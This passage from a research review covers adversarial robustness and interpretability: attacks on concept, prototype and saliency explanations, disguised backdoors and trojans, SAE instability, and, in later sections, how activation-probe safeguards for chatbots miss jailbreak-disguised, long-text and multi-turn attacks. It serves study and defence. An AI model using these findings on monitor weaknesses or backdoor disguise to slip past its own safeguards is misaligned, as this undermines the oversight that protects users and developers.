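A distance of 4,200 is also impossible within the concept space. Each of the 312 concept scores lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If changing a correct prediction required moving the scores by 4,200, no possible scores could change it, and the model would give the same answer for every bird. With 15 equally common species, such a model would be right about 7% of the time, not 61.6%.

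A few extreme values can't explain the average of 4,249.58. The reported distances match one divided by the average "attackability", which for each image is one divided by its distance. Such an average stays low if even a small share of the distances is low, so it could reach 4,249.58 only if at most 0.4% of the images had a distance of 17.7 or less. The average may be so high because Sridhar's main algorithm uses a formula that brings all the other classes to a tie just behind the target. An attacker only needs the target class to score highest, so the formula can greatly overstate the necessary change.

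The defence may still make the model somewhat more robust, but these distances don't establish how much, because a real attacker changes pixels, and a tiny change in the pixels can cause a large change in the concepts. Sridhar shows two attacked photographs on which the defended model keeps its prediction, but doesn't report the model's robust accuracy under pixel attacks. Sridhar also claims to present the first systematic study of attacks on concepts, overlooking the work of Sinha and colleagues three years earlier.

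Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, make a more careful argument about how errors spread from concepts to labels. In their bottleneck model, a neural network estimates the probability of each combination of attributes, such as colour and shape, and a probabilistic circuit gives the probability of each class for a given combination. If an attack moves 10% of the probability from some combinations to others, it can move at most 10% of the probability between classes. The circuit never amplifies the damage, whereas a weighted sum with large weights can. But if the attack completely fools the network that recognises the attributes, the limit is 100%.

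Chen and Zhao then change how the model combines the two parts, so that it can tolerate some wrong attributes. Suppose every pair of traffic signs differs in at least three attributes, and a no-entry sign is red and round and has a slash. If an attack makes the sign look blue to the network, the combination "blue, round, slash" is still closer to the no-entry sign than to any other. The new method counts the probability of nearby combinations towards the no-entry sign, much as an error-correcting code repairs a damaged message. With a minimum of three differences, it can correct one wrong attribute but not two. Chen and Zhao report that the method is more robust than existing concept bottleneck models under three types of attack, and prove that it involves a trade-off with accuracy on clean inputs.

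### Prototypes that only look similar

A prototype network explains a decision by comparing its input with examples. It might classify a bird as an auklet because the bird's head resembles a patch from a training photograph of an auklet. But the network compares the activations that patches produce rather than the pictures themselves, and two patches with similar activations may look nothing alike to a person.

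Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed how far the two kinds of similarity can diverge. They took ProtoViT, a prototype network that recognises bird species, and replaced each stored bird patch with the patch from a collection of car photographs whose activations were most similar. They then trained the model further. Its accuracy on birds was:

| Network inside ProtoViT | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
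|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

In one case, the DeiT-Small version identified a least auklet mainly because the activations for its eye resembled those for a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. The explanation is faithful in a narrow sense, since the network does make that comparison, but people learn little from it about what the network has recognised in the bird. Explanations with bird prototypes could have the same problem, and it would be harder to notice because the matching pictures would look sensible.

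This attack doesn't measure robust accuracy, because it changes the model rather than the input. It matters when someone receives a model from a source they don't trust and uses the prototypes to check it. Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, so that a small patch in the corner of a medical image changed the diagnosis. In the version they call disguised, they trained the network to keep nearly the same explanation when the patch was present. In one network that classified skin lesions, the patch changed 91.0% of the predictions, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 87.6% to 87.5%. Researchers had already hidden backdoors from post-hoc explanations, and these results show that building the explanation into the model doesn't remove that risk.

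Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottleneck models resist prototype substitution because labelled examples tie each concept to its name. They also expect a person to spot a backdoor more easily by comparing the named concepts with the image. These are arguments rather than experimental results, and Sinha and colleagues found fragile concepts, which suggests that names alone give little protection against changes to the input.

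The available comparison of prediction robustness doesn't favour prototypes either. Zhang and colleagues also tested PixPNet, a prototype network that links its decisions to specific parts of the image, on generated images of birds. PixPNet changed its prediction more often than an ordinary ResNet in all four settings they report. With latent noise of strength 0.1, for example, it changed its prediction 44.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the ResNet.

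### Where guarantees are possible

A simple prototype classifier that compares inputs directly has a robustness guarantee. Suppose an input is at distance 3 from the nearest prototype of the correct class and 7 from the nearest prototype of any other class. Moving the input by less than 2 leaves it less than 5 from the first and more than 5 from every prototype of the other classes, so the prediction can't change. In general, the safe distance is half the difference between the two distances.

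The guarantee weakens when a neural network processes the input first, because it then applies to distances between activations. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves that the guarantee carries over to the input if the network never stretches distances from that input by more than a factor L. A safe distance of ε between activations then becomes a safe distance of ε/L in the input. If L is 4 in the example, the safe distance falls from 2 to 0.5.

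To keep L small, Khan and colleagues add random noise to each training image and penalise the network if the activations move too far. This takes less computation than adversarial training, but random noise is a weak test of the worst case. On MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, the worst small change can move the activations up to √784 = 28 times as far as typical random noise of the same size. The training therefore doesn't establish the value of L that the theorem needs, so Khan and colleagues describe their robustness results as empirical rather than certified.

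On MNIST, their prototype classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent at ε = 0.20, while accuracy essentially collapsed for all the models trained without the penalty. Prototypes alone were therefore not enough to protect a deep model. Adversarial training kept much higher accuracy at a larger perturbation limit in Boopathy and colleagues' MNIST tests, although the networks and attacks differ.

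Small decision trees are a clear example of models that are both readable and provably robust. Suppose a tree asks whether the first feature is above 0.5 and then whether the second is above 0.3. For the input (0.8, 0.4), both answers are yes, with margins of 0.3 and 0.1. An attacker who can change each feature by less than 0.1 can't alter either answer, so the prediction stays the same. Anyone can check this by subtraction, using the same questions that explain the decision.

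A short tree can still be fragile if its thresholds lie close to the data. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) therefore studied data in which different classes lie at least a certain distance apart, which leaves room to place thresholds well away from the examples on either side. They proved upper and lower bounds on the tree size such data require, and gave an algorithm with guarantees for accuracy, robustness and interpretability under their assumptions.

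These guarantees are most useful when the inputs are already meaningful to people, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. A tree that tests individual pixels would need very many tests to recognise a bird, and people would learn little from reading them. A tree could instead test for concepts that a neural network detects, but its margins would then apply to the concept scores, which an attacker might be able to change by altering the image very slightly.

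## Attacks on explanations and attacks that use them

An attacker can also leave a model's prediction alone and change the explanation that people see. If a doctor uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy, a false map could do harm even when the diagnosis is right. Two functions of a single number x show that stable predictions and stable explanations are different properties:

$$f(x)=0.01\,\sin(100x)\qquad\qquad g(x)=100x$$

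The output of f stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so no change in x can move it by more than 0.02. Its gradient, cos(100x), drops from +1 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 0.0314. A gradient explanation would therefore have opposite signs for two almost identical inputs. The gradient of g is 100 everywhere, so its explanation never changes, but a shift of 0.1 in x moves the output by 10. Boopathy and colleagues' proof that stable maps protect a prediction doesn't cover g, because the proof applies only to maps whose entries add up to the score.

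### Changing the map but not the label

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) attacked three saliency methods on 512 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 8. In one case the network still labelled the picture "trailer truck", but the saliency map now highlighted a cloud above the truck instead of the truck itself.

Even random changes of this size left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. This figure overstates how much the maps changed, because a typical ImageNet input has about 50,000 pixels and the measure covers only the top 2%. The random changes left the overall shape of the maps much the same, but the deliberate attacks did far more damage.

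Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating which training examples affected it most. In a network that tells roses from sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after the attack. For one sunflower image, the most influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident that the flower was a sunflower.

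An attacker can even choose what the new map looks like. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) gave a picture of a dog the saliency map of a cat, and made another map display the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. No predicted label changed, and the network's output typically changed by about 0.001.

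### Why small changes can redirect a gradient

The Hessian, H, measures how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. For a small perturbation δ and a class score S,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

A linear model's Hessian is zero, so changing its inputs can't change its gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that if a model has any curvature, having many inputs makes its gradient easier to attack. Their example applies a curved function to a weighted sum of the inputs. As in the fast gradient attack, small shifts to all the inputs add up to a large change in the sum, which can greatly change the gradient.

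This example is limited because every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the pixels and the rescaled map unchanged. Changing the ranking requires a network with several units that respond to different inputs, so that a small perturbation can switch some off and others on. In such networks, the direction that changes the explanation fastest can be perpendicular to the one that changes the prediction fastest, which is why an attacker can change one without changing the other.

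Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All the images that give exactly the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the output constant, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. On a circle with a radius of 0.01, for example, the perpendicular direction reverses after a journey of only 0.0314. In general,

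$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,p_0)$$

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ_max is the sharpest curvature nearby, and d is the distance between two images measured along the surface. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two images that look the same may be far enough apart for their explanations to differ completely. The bound also requires smooth units. A ReLU has a kink where its curvature is infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing for an ordinary ReLU network.

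### Stability against fidelity

To make explanations harder to manipulate, Dombrowski and colleagues computed them from a copy of the network in which they replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve. They left the model that made the predictions unchanged. Their method recovered the original explanation maps from manipulated images, and the smoothed maps were harder to manipulate even for an attacker who targeted them directly.

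But the new map describes the smoothed copy of the network, not the original. If a ReLU unit's weighted sum is −0.1, the unit is off, so its gradient is zero and small changes to its inputs have no effect. With the amount of smoothing that Dombrowski and colleagues found to work well, the softplus version has a slope of about 0.48 at the same point. The smoothed map would therefore mark inputs that currently have no influence through that unit.

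No other explanation method can escape this conflict if its job is to report the gradient. Suppose the true gradients at two nearby inputs differ by D, and the explanation changes by at most s between them. At one of the two inputs, the explanation must then be wrong by at least

$$\frac{D-s}{2}$$

For f, the gradients differ by 2, so an explanation that stays constant is wrong by at least 1 somewhere, which is as large as the gradient ever gets. If a model is this sensitive, a faithful explanation has to be just as sensitive. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own attacks, saying that the saliency method "correctly" captures the network's sensitivity at both inputs and that the fragility lies in the network.

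But an explanation could be faithful to something other than the gradient at a single point. Averaging the gradient of f over one full wave gives zero, which is wrong for a change of 0.001 in x but describes larger changes well, because they hardly affect the output. The average of a model's gradients over noisy copies of an input is exactly the gradient of its average output over those copies. A smoothed map can therefore faithfully describe the effect of larger changes, as long as whoever publishes it says that is what it shows. Someone looking for the model's weak points still needs the unsmoothed map.

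*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. Testing for robustness could plausibly help them rule explanations out. If a map reverses after an invisible change to the image, it can't be a general account of how the network recognises dogs. But stability is poor evidence that an explanation is right, because a method that marked the centre of every image would be perfectly stable.

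Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model. A robust model therefore gets robust explanations automatically. A fragile model can also have more stable explanations, but they may be less faithful. For raw gradients, it isn't enough that the model's output barely changes, since f meets that condition and its gradient still reverses. Limiting the slope helps because two gradients of length at most L can differ by at most 2L, although the ranking of the pixels may still change.

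### Smoothing the model instead

The natural response is to train a model whose gradients are stable, so that a faithful explanation of it will be stable too. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) tried to do this with weight decay, smooth units in place of ReLUs, and a penalty on the size of the Hessian. If the Hessian's size never exceeds H*, moving the input a distance d can change the gradient by at most H* times d. Other researchers had already proposed a similar penalty to defend against attacks on predictions, so the two fields can use similar training methods here.

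All three made explanations more stable on CIFAR-10, especially in combination, but the main test used random noise rather than a deliberate attack. Computing the Hessian exactly takes one backward pass through the network for every input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues used a random estimate instead, which needs only a few extra passes.

Making explanations stable may also reduce accuracy, because a model whose gradient never changes is linear. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates this with two interlocking crescents of points, which no straight line can separate. Its training method for stable explanations made the classifier's boundary straighter. At extreme settings, which nobody would choose in practice, the classifier approached a linear model, with a "considerable performance trade-off". *Robust Ranking Explanations*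 (Chen et al., 2023) reports more stable explanations with no loss of accuracy on several kinds of network and data. Its method aims to keep the most important features at the top of the ranking, which is easier than keeping the whole map constant.

Stable explanations don't guarantee stable predictions, as g shows, or vice versa. In the crescents experiment, training with a certificate for the prediction did not straighten the boundary and could produce misleading gradients. Someone who needs both stable explanations and stable predictions therefore has to test for both. However, Chen et al. prove a connection between their method and adversarial training, so training for one may sometimes help with the other.

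### Models that hide what they use

The attacker may also be the company that built the model. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by income and subtracts 5 points from members of a certain group, and the application form contains a code that matches group membership for every real applicant. The lender can subtract the 5 points based on the code instead. Every decision stays the same, but the gradient with respect to group membership is now zero, so an auditor who looks only at that gradient will find no discrimination.

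*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves a general version of this. A developer can keep the model's outputs on the data manifold unchanged and still freely choose the off-manifold part of its gradients. One remedy is to keep only the on-manifold part of the gradients. In the lending example, real applicants always have the same value for group and code, so this remedy gives both versions of the model the same explanation, −2.5 for each feature. The off-manifold part is already small in the robust networks that Srinivas and colleagues describe, but a developer who wants to hide something has no reason to train one.

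LIME, and SHAP in its usual form, test a model on altered versions of an input instead of using gradients. Many of these versions don't resemble real data, so a developer can build a model that treats them differently from real inputs. Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that the technique can make a biased classifier's explanation look completely innocuous. The disguised backdoors that Baniecki and Biecek planted in prototype networks similarly hide what the model uses to make predictions.

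### Sparse autoencoders under small changes of wording

Researchers now use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to describe what a language model represents, and these descriptions can also be unstable. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed one token (a word or part of a word) in short texts and compared the most active SAE features before and after.

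In their main experiment, on the model Gemma 2 9B, the attack left only about 20–30% of these features in common with the original text. It could also nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text. Attacks on single features that had been strongly active could switch off about 90% of them. Non-adversarial changes had a smaller effect. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap with the original text to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE, but never switched any of the selected features on or off.

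Li and colleagues conclude that the SAE features changed although the language model's representation stayed largely the same. Their evidence comes from activation probes trained to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attack, the probes missed this property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and at most 1.5 points more often for Gemma 2 9B. The model therefore still represented the broad property, but the probes didn't measure the text's many other properties. The model's summaries of the texts also sometimes changed. Even a one-token change, such as adding "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Some of the changes in the SAE features may therefore have accurately reflected changes in the model's representation.

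Li and colleagues aimed their attack at the SAE, so their results also don't show that probes are more secure. A probe might do just as badly against an attack aimed at it. Probe security matters because some deployed safeguards use probes.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found one source of the instability. They studied TopK SAEs, which score every feature and keep only the k highest. If k is 2 and the top scores are 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00, a shift of 0.02 is enough to swap the second feature for the third. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes on GPT-2, an older language model, and checked which features stayed active when a text was paraphrased. The results for rare features, averaged over the three sizes, were:

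| Features kept (k) | Rare features still active after a paraphrase | Inputs with a near tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Dictionary size made little difference. Common features stayed fairly stable, but rare features near the cutoff nearly always dropped out. Yet in the largest dictionary, raising k from 32 to 128 cut the reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89. A researcher who chose the SAE with the lowest error would therefore have chosen the one with the least reliable rare features.

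The comparison is limited because each SAE learns its own features, so the "rare" group differs at each value of k, and a larger k also lets in weaker features. Some features may represent a particular word, and those should switch off when a paraphrase removes it. Huang and colleagues also trained an SAE to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors in the paraphrase. This raised the stability of rare features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, while reconstruction stayed close to its previous level. At least some of the instability therefore comes from the SAE's training, and researchers can reduce it without changing the language model.

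### What explanations reveal to outsiders

Faithful explanations can also help people copy a model. Someone who sees only the scores of a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs needs 10,001 queries to work out its weights and constant, because each score gives one equation. If the classifier also returns the gradient as an explanation, a single query reveals all 10,000 weights.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU units. The number of gradients an outsider needs grows only as

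$$O(h\log h)$$

however many inputs the network has. The gradient of such a network stays constant until a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps by an amount that reveals the unit's weights. The outsider therefore has to find h jumps, and the search for each one takes a number of queries that grows like log h. With 100 units, h log₂ h is about 660, which has to be multiplied by some constant. If the network has 10,000 inputs, it has about a million weights, so scores alone would take on the order of a million queries.

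The theorem assumes exact gradients at inputs the outsider chooses, and it covers networks far simpler than most in use. A blurred heat map of one photograph reveals much less than those gradients. But the details that make an explanation faithful also make the copy accurate, and an outsider with a good copy can attack it with full knowledge of its parameters, then try the resulting inputs on the original.

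However, withholding explanations is weak protection because it makes attacks harder without making the model robust. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can build an approximate copy of a model from its outputs alone. Ordinary attacks also often transfer between networks, as they did in Nakkiran's experiments.

Secrecy also hampers auditors. An auditor who sees only a company's explanations can't tell whether they come from a smoothed copy or from a model built to look innocent. With access to the model, the auditor can compute the gradients, choose the inputs and check whether the explanations match the model's behaviour. The company could give auditors this full access while limiting the number and precision of explanations available to everyone else. This would work less well for someone refused a loan, who would face the same limits but needs an explanation faithful enough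 to challenge the decision.

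## Case studies and deployed safeguards that use interpretability tools

An auditor with full access to a model can look for weaknesses as well as check explanations. People have found real weaknesses in image networks this way, and companies now run activation probes on the messages users send to their chatbots. For these uses, a tool only has to help find or block failures, not fully explain the model.

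### Finding weaknesses in image networks

In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues published activation atlases, which map what an image network responds to. They grouped similar activations from a million images and generated a picture of what each group represents. The pictures suggested that the network associated baseballs with great white sharks. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled it a great white shark.

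Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported a similar case in 2021. They found multimodal neurons in CLIP, units that respond to the same subject in a photograph, a drawing or a written word. A written word might therefore be enough to change how CLIP classifies an object. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod.

These attacks required someone to work out what the network associates with a class, unlike the noise added to the panda picture. They also fall outside the usual threat model, because people can easily see the baseball added to the whale picture.

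In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used adversarial attacks to understand a network. They altered the activations of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the perturbations appeared as visible features that a person could describe. They then predicted which features the network wrongly associated with a class, and tested the predictions by pasting one natural image into another.

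Both kinds of case fit Casper's claims that interpretability tools help people design attacks and that attacks help people interpret models. But a list of successes doesn't show how often people guess wrong or how many weaknesses they miss.

### Planted flaws

Researchers can test interpretability tools by planting flaws in a network, so that they know what the tools should find. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan, also called a backdoor, makes a network give a chosen wrong label when a trigger is present. Planting the trojans lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

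| Type of trojan (four of each) | Example of a trigger | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley face pasted into the picture | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | The whole picture repainted to look like jaguar fur | 82.0–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork that was already in the photograph | 30.8–42.8% |

The team first ran 16 saliency methods on images that contained a patch trigger and compared the resulting maps with the patch's true position. Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. The test was also easier than real use, because someone looking for an unknown flaw might not have any images that contain the trigger.

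They then tested nine methods that generate images to show what makes the network choose a particular label. For each method, 100 people looked at the generated images and picked each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would score 12.5% on average. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. Even a score of 50% would overstate recognition, since people who recognised the trigger 43% of the time and guessed otherwise would reach it.

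People did best when they saw the images from all nine methods together, though the advantage was not statistically significant. None of the methods succeeded on the style trojans.

Three of the best methods came from research on attacks: the 2021 method, a variant of it, and SNAFUE, which searches natural photographs for ones that produce activations similar to those of a generated attack. This is direct evidence that attack research has produced useful interpretability tools, though none of them is reliable. Pictures of what the network's inner units respond to were less useful than pictures of what its output for the wrong label responds to.

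Finding a real bug is probably harder than identifying a trojan in this test, because real users don't get a list of eight possible answers and networks tend to learn planted associations unusually strongly. But 12 trojans are a small sample, and Casper and colleagues caution that a tool could fail on them and still be valuable elsewhere.

### Training against flaws nobody has found

Latent adversarial training tries to remove weaknesses without anyone having to find them first. It perturbs a network's activations instead of its inputs. If f is the part of the network before a chosen layer and g is the part after it, the training objective is

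$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

In the RSA-2048 example, an adversary can't produce the secret factors but might find a change in the activations that has the same effect. The method therefore has the same aim as Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training, but doesn't require an overseer to understand the activations. A disadvantage is that training can also guard against failures that would never occur, because some of the perturbed activations may not correspond to any real input.

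In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) planted trojans in three kinds of model and then trained the models further on data without the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random perturbations of the activations. They plotted the best trade-offs between clean and robust performance and summarised the results by the area under the curve.

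On ImageNet, latent adversarial training improved this area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for patch trojans. The advantage was only 1.5% for natural-feature trojans and about 1% with a classifier for detecting descriptions of injuries.

The results for Llama 2 7B, a chatbot model, were mixed. Latent adversarial training removed trojans better on one dataset and worse on another, although the trojans were the same. Under some settings, all three methods further entrenched a trojan. In the image experiment, most versions of the network that received ordinary adversarial training became more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks. Training for robustness within one threat model can thus reduce robustness outside it.

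Later versions aim the perturbation at a particular behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version in which the adversary tries to make a harmful answer more likely and a harmless one less likely, while training does the opposite. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses information about circuits to make latent adversarial training more efficient. Here interpretability research helps robust training, though the study covers only classifiers built from language models.

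### Whether robust language models are easier to read

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined how training affects the way a chatbot represents requests it should refuse. They compared three versions of the Llama 2 7B chatbot: the ordinary one, one trained against perturbed word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the network's input), and one given latent adversarial training. They measured how activations differed between 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, then looked for the directions that accounted for most of the variation in these differences.

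| Version of Llama 2 7B | First direction | Second direction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Trained against perturbed word embeddings | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Latent adversarial training therefore made the difference between harmful and harmless requests easier to summarise with a few directions, while training on perturbed embeddings did not. A short summary is not necessarily easier to understand, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly what the directions mean. The directions may partly reflect differences in topic or wording, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. In the team's plots of the activations themselves, the two kinds of request also seemed less clearly separated after latent adversarial training.

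Understanding where a safeguard sits inside a model can also help someone remove it.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison using GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained copies of the model further on the same billion tokens, some normally and some against perturbed word embeddings. The attack raised the normally trained copy's loss by 1.642 and the most robust copy's by 0.362. Both still scored over 99% on the task studied, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

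On this task, 1,612 SAE features were active in the ordinary model and 1,196 in the robust one, a drop of 26%. The SAE's reconstruction error fell by only 2.65%. To find out whether the computation was simpler too, Elimadi looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced the behaviour. He kept the most important connections between the model's parts and gave all the others the values they would have if the names in the sentence were swapped. The circuit's faithfulness is

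$$F=\frac{Y_{\text{circuit}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{original}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}}$$

where Y is how strongly the model prefers the correct name. If Y is 4 for the original sentence, −4 for the swapped one and 3.2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 7.2/8, or 90%.

| Required faithfulness | Connections needed, ordinary model | Connections needed, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
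| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model is simpler only when the explanation has to be nearly complete. A rough explanation requires fewer connections in the ordinary model. A nearly complete one (95%) requires about half of the ordinary model's 32,491 connections, compared with about 6% in the robust model. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the true ratio at 95% could be anywhere from 4 to 16. The robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in all four robust models that passed his checks and with a second set of training text.

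This is the best evidence so far that robust training can simplify a language model's computation as well as its representations. However, it covers one small model and one task, and 2,000 connections are still very hard for a person to follow. The robust model's score on a second task, comparing years, fell from 0.671 to 0.442.

### Probes as misuse classifiers

Several current safeguards use activation probes, which are much simpler than circuits. Researchers first used probes to learn what information a network's layers contain. As a safeguard, a probe only has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and its developers don't need to know which features it relies on. SAE features could serve the same purpose, but Li and colleagues warn that these features may be too fragile for monitoring without further processing.

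Probes are attractive mainly because they require little extra computation. They reuse activations that the chatbot computes anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe reading all 46 layers of a mid-sized model, with 4,096 numbers per layer, needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

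*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic previously protected its chatbots with two separate classifiers, one that read the user's message and another that read the chatbot's answer. In the new system, a probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to determine whether to block the exchange.

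Anthropic had testers try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them.

| System | Cost relative to the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
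| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is clear. The reduction in refusals is less so. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that 0.05% is far below the 0.38% reported for the original 2025 system, but their own version of that system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the one with the probe. (These figures are not exactly false-positive rates, because some of the refused requests may really have been harmful.)

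The evidence that the probe made the system harder to attack is also weak. If the new system were as vulnerable as the two-classifier cascade, which used a small classifier followed by a larger one, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. Even at the first system's vulnerability rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different chatbots, and the questions and rewards for testers changed over time. The counts don't include every weakness, because experts outside the reward programme broke the two-classifier cascade with attacks that worked on all the questions.

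A separate test on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts is better evidence that probes help. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Its scores were also less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than a second language-model classifier's scores were, so combining the probe with the Haiku classifier caught more attacks than either did alone. But recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so this test doesn't show how well the probe would resist someone trying to fool it.

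OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to monitor its models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### How probes cope with new kinds of input

Google DeepMind has published more detail about where probes fail. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on inputs that differed from the training data, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to act as a classifier:

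| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary short request | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 14.09% | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% |
| Flags a harmless request with very long text | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% |
| Misses a short attack request | 8.58% | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% |
| Misses an attack request in very long text | 6.06% | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% |
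| Misses an attack that develops over a conversation | 13.51% | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% |
| Misses a request disguised with a known jailbreak | 8.74% | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% |
| Misses a request that another model has disguised as a story | 20.65% | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% |

The simple probe fails on long text because it averages its scores over every token. Suppose 200 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and harmless tokens score −1. With 200 harmless tokens, the average is +2, but with 900,000 it is about −1, nearly the same as for harmless text alone. Using only the highest token scores solves this problem but gives harmless text more chances to set off an alarm. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless requests.

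The selected probe instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It worked on long text despite being trained only on short text. An attention probe trained directly on long text also worked, missing only 1.34% of long attacks, but was 22 times as expensive to train.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are attacks. At its error rates for short requests, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless ones, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real. This is why both companies use a probe to decide which requests need a closer look. Kramár and colleagues found that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer weighted errors than using Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, although the margins of error were wide.

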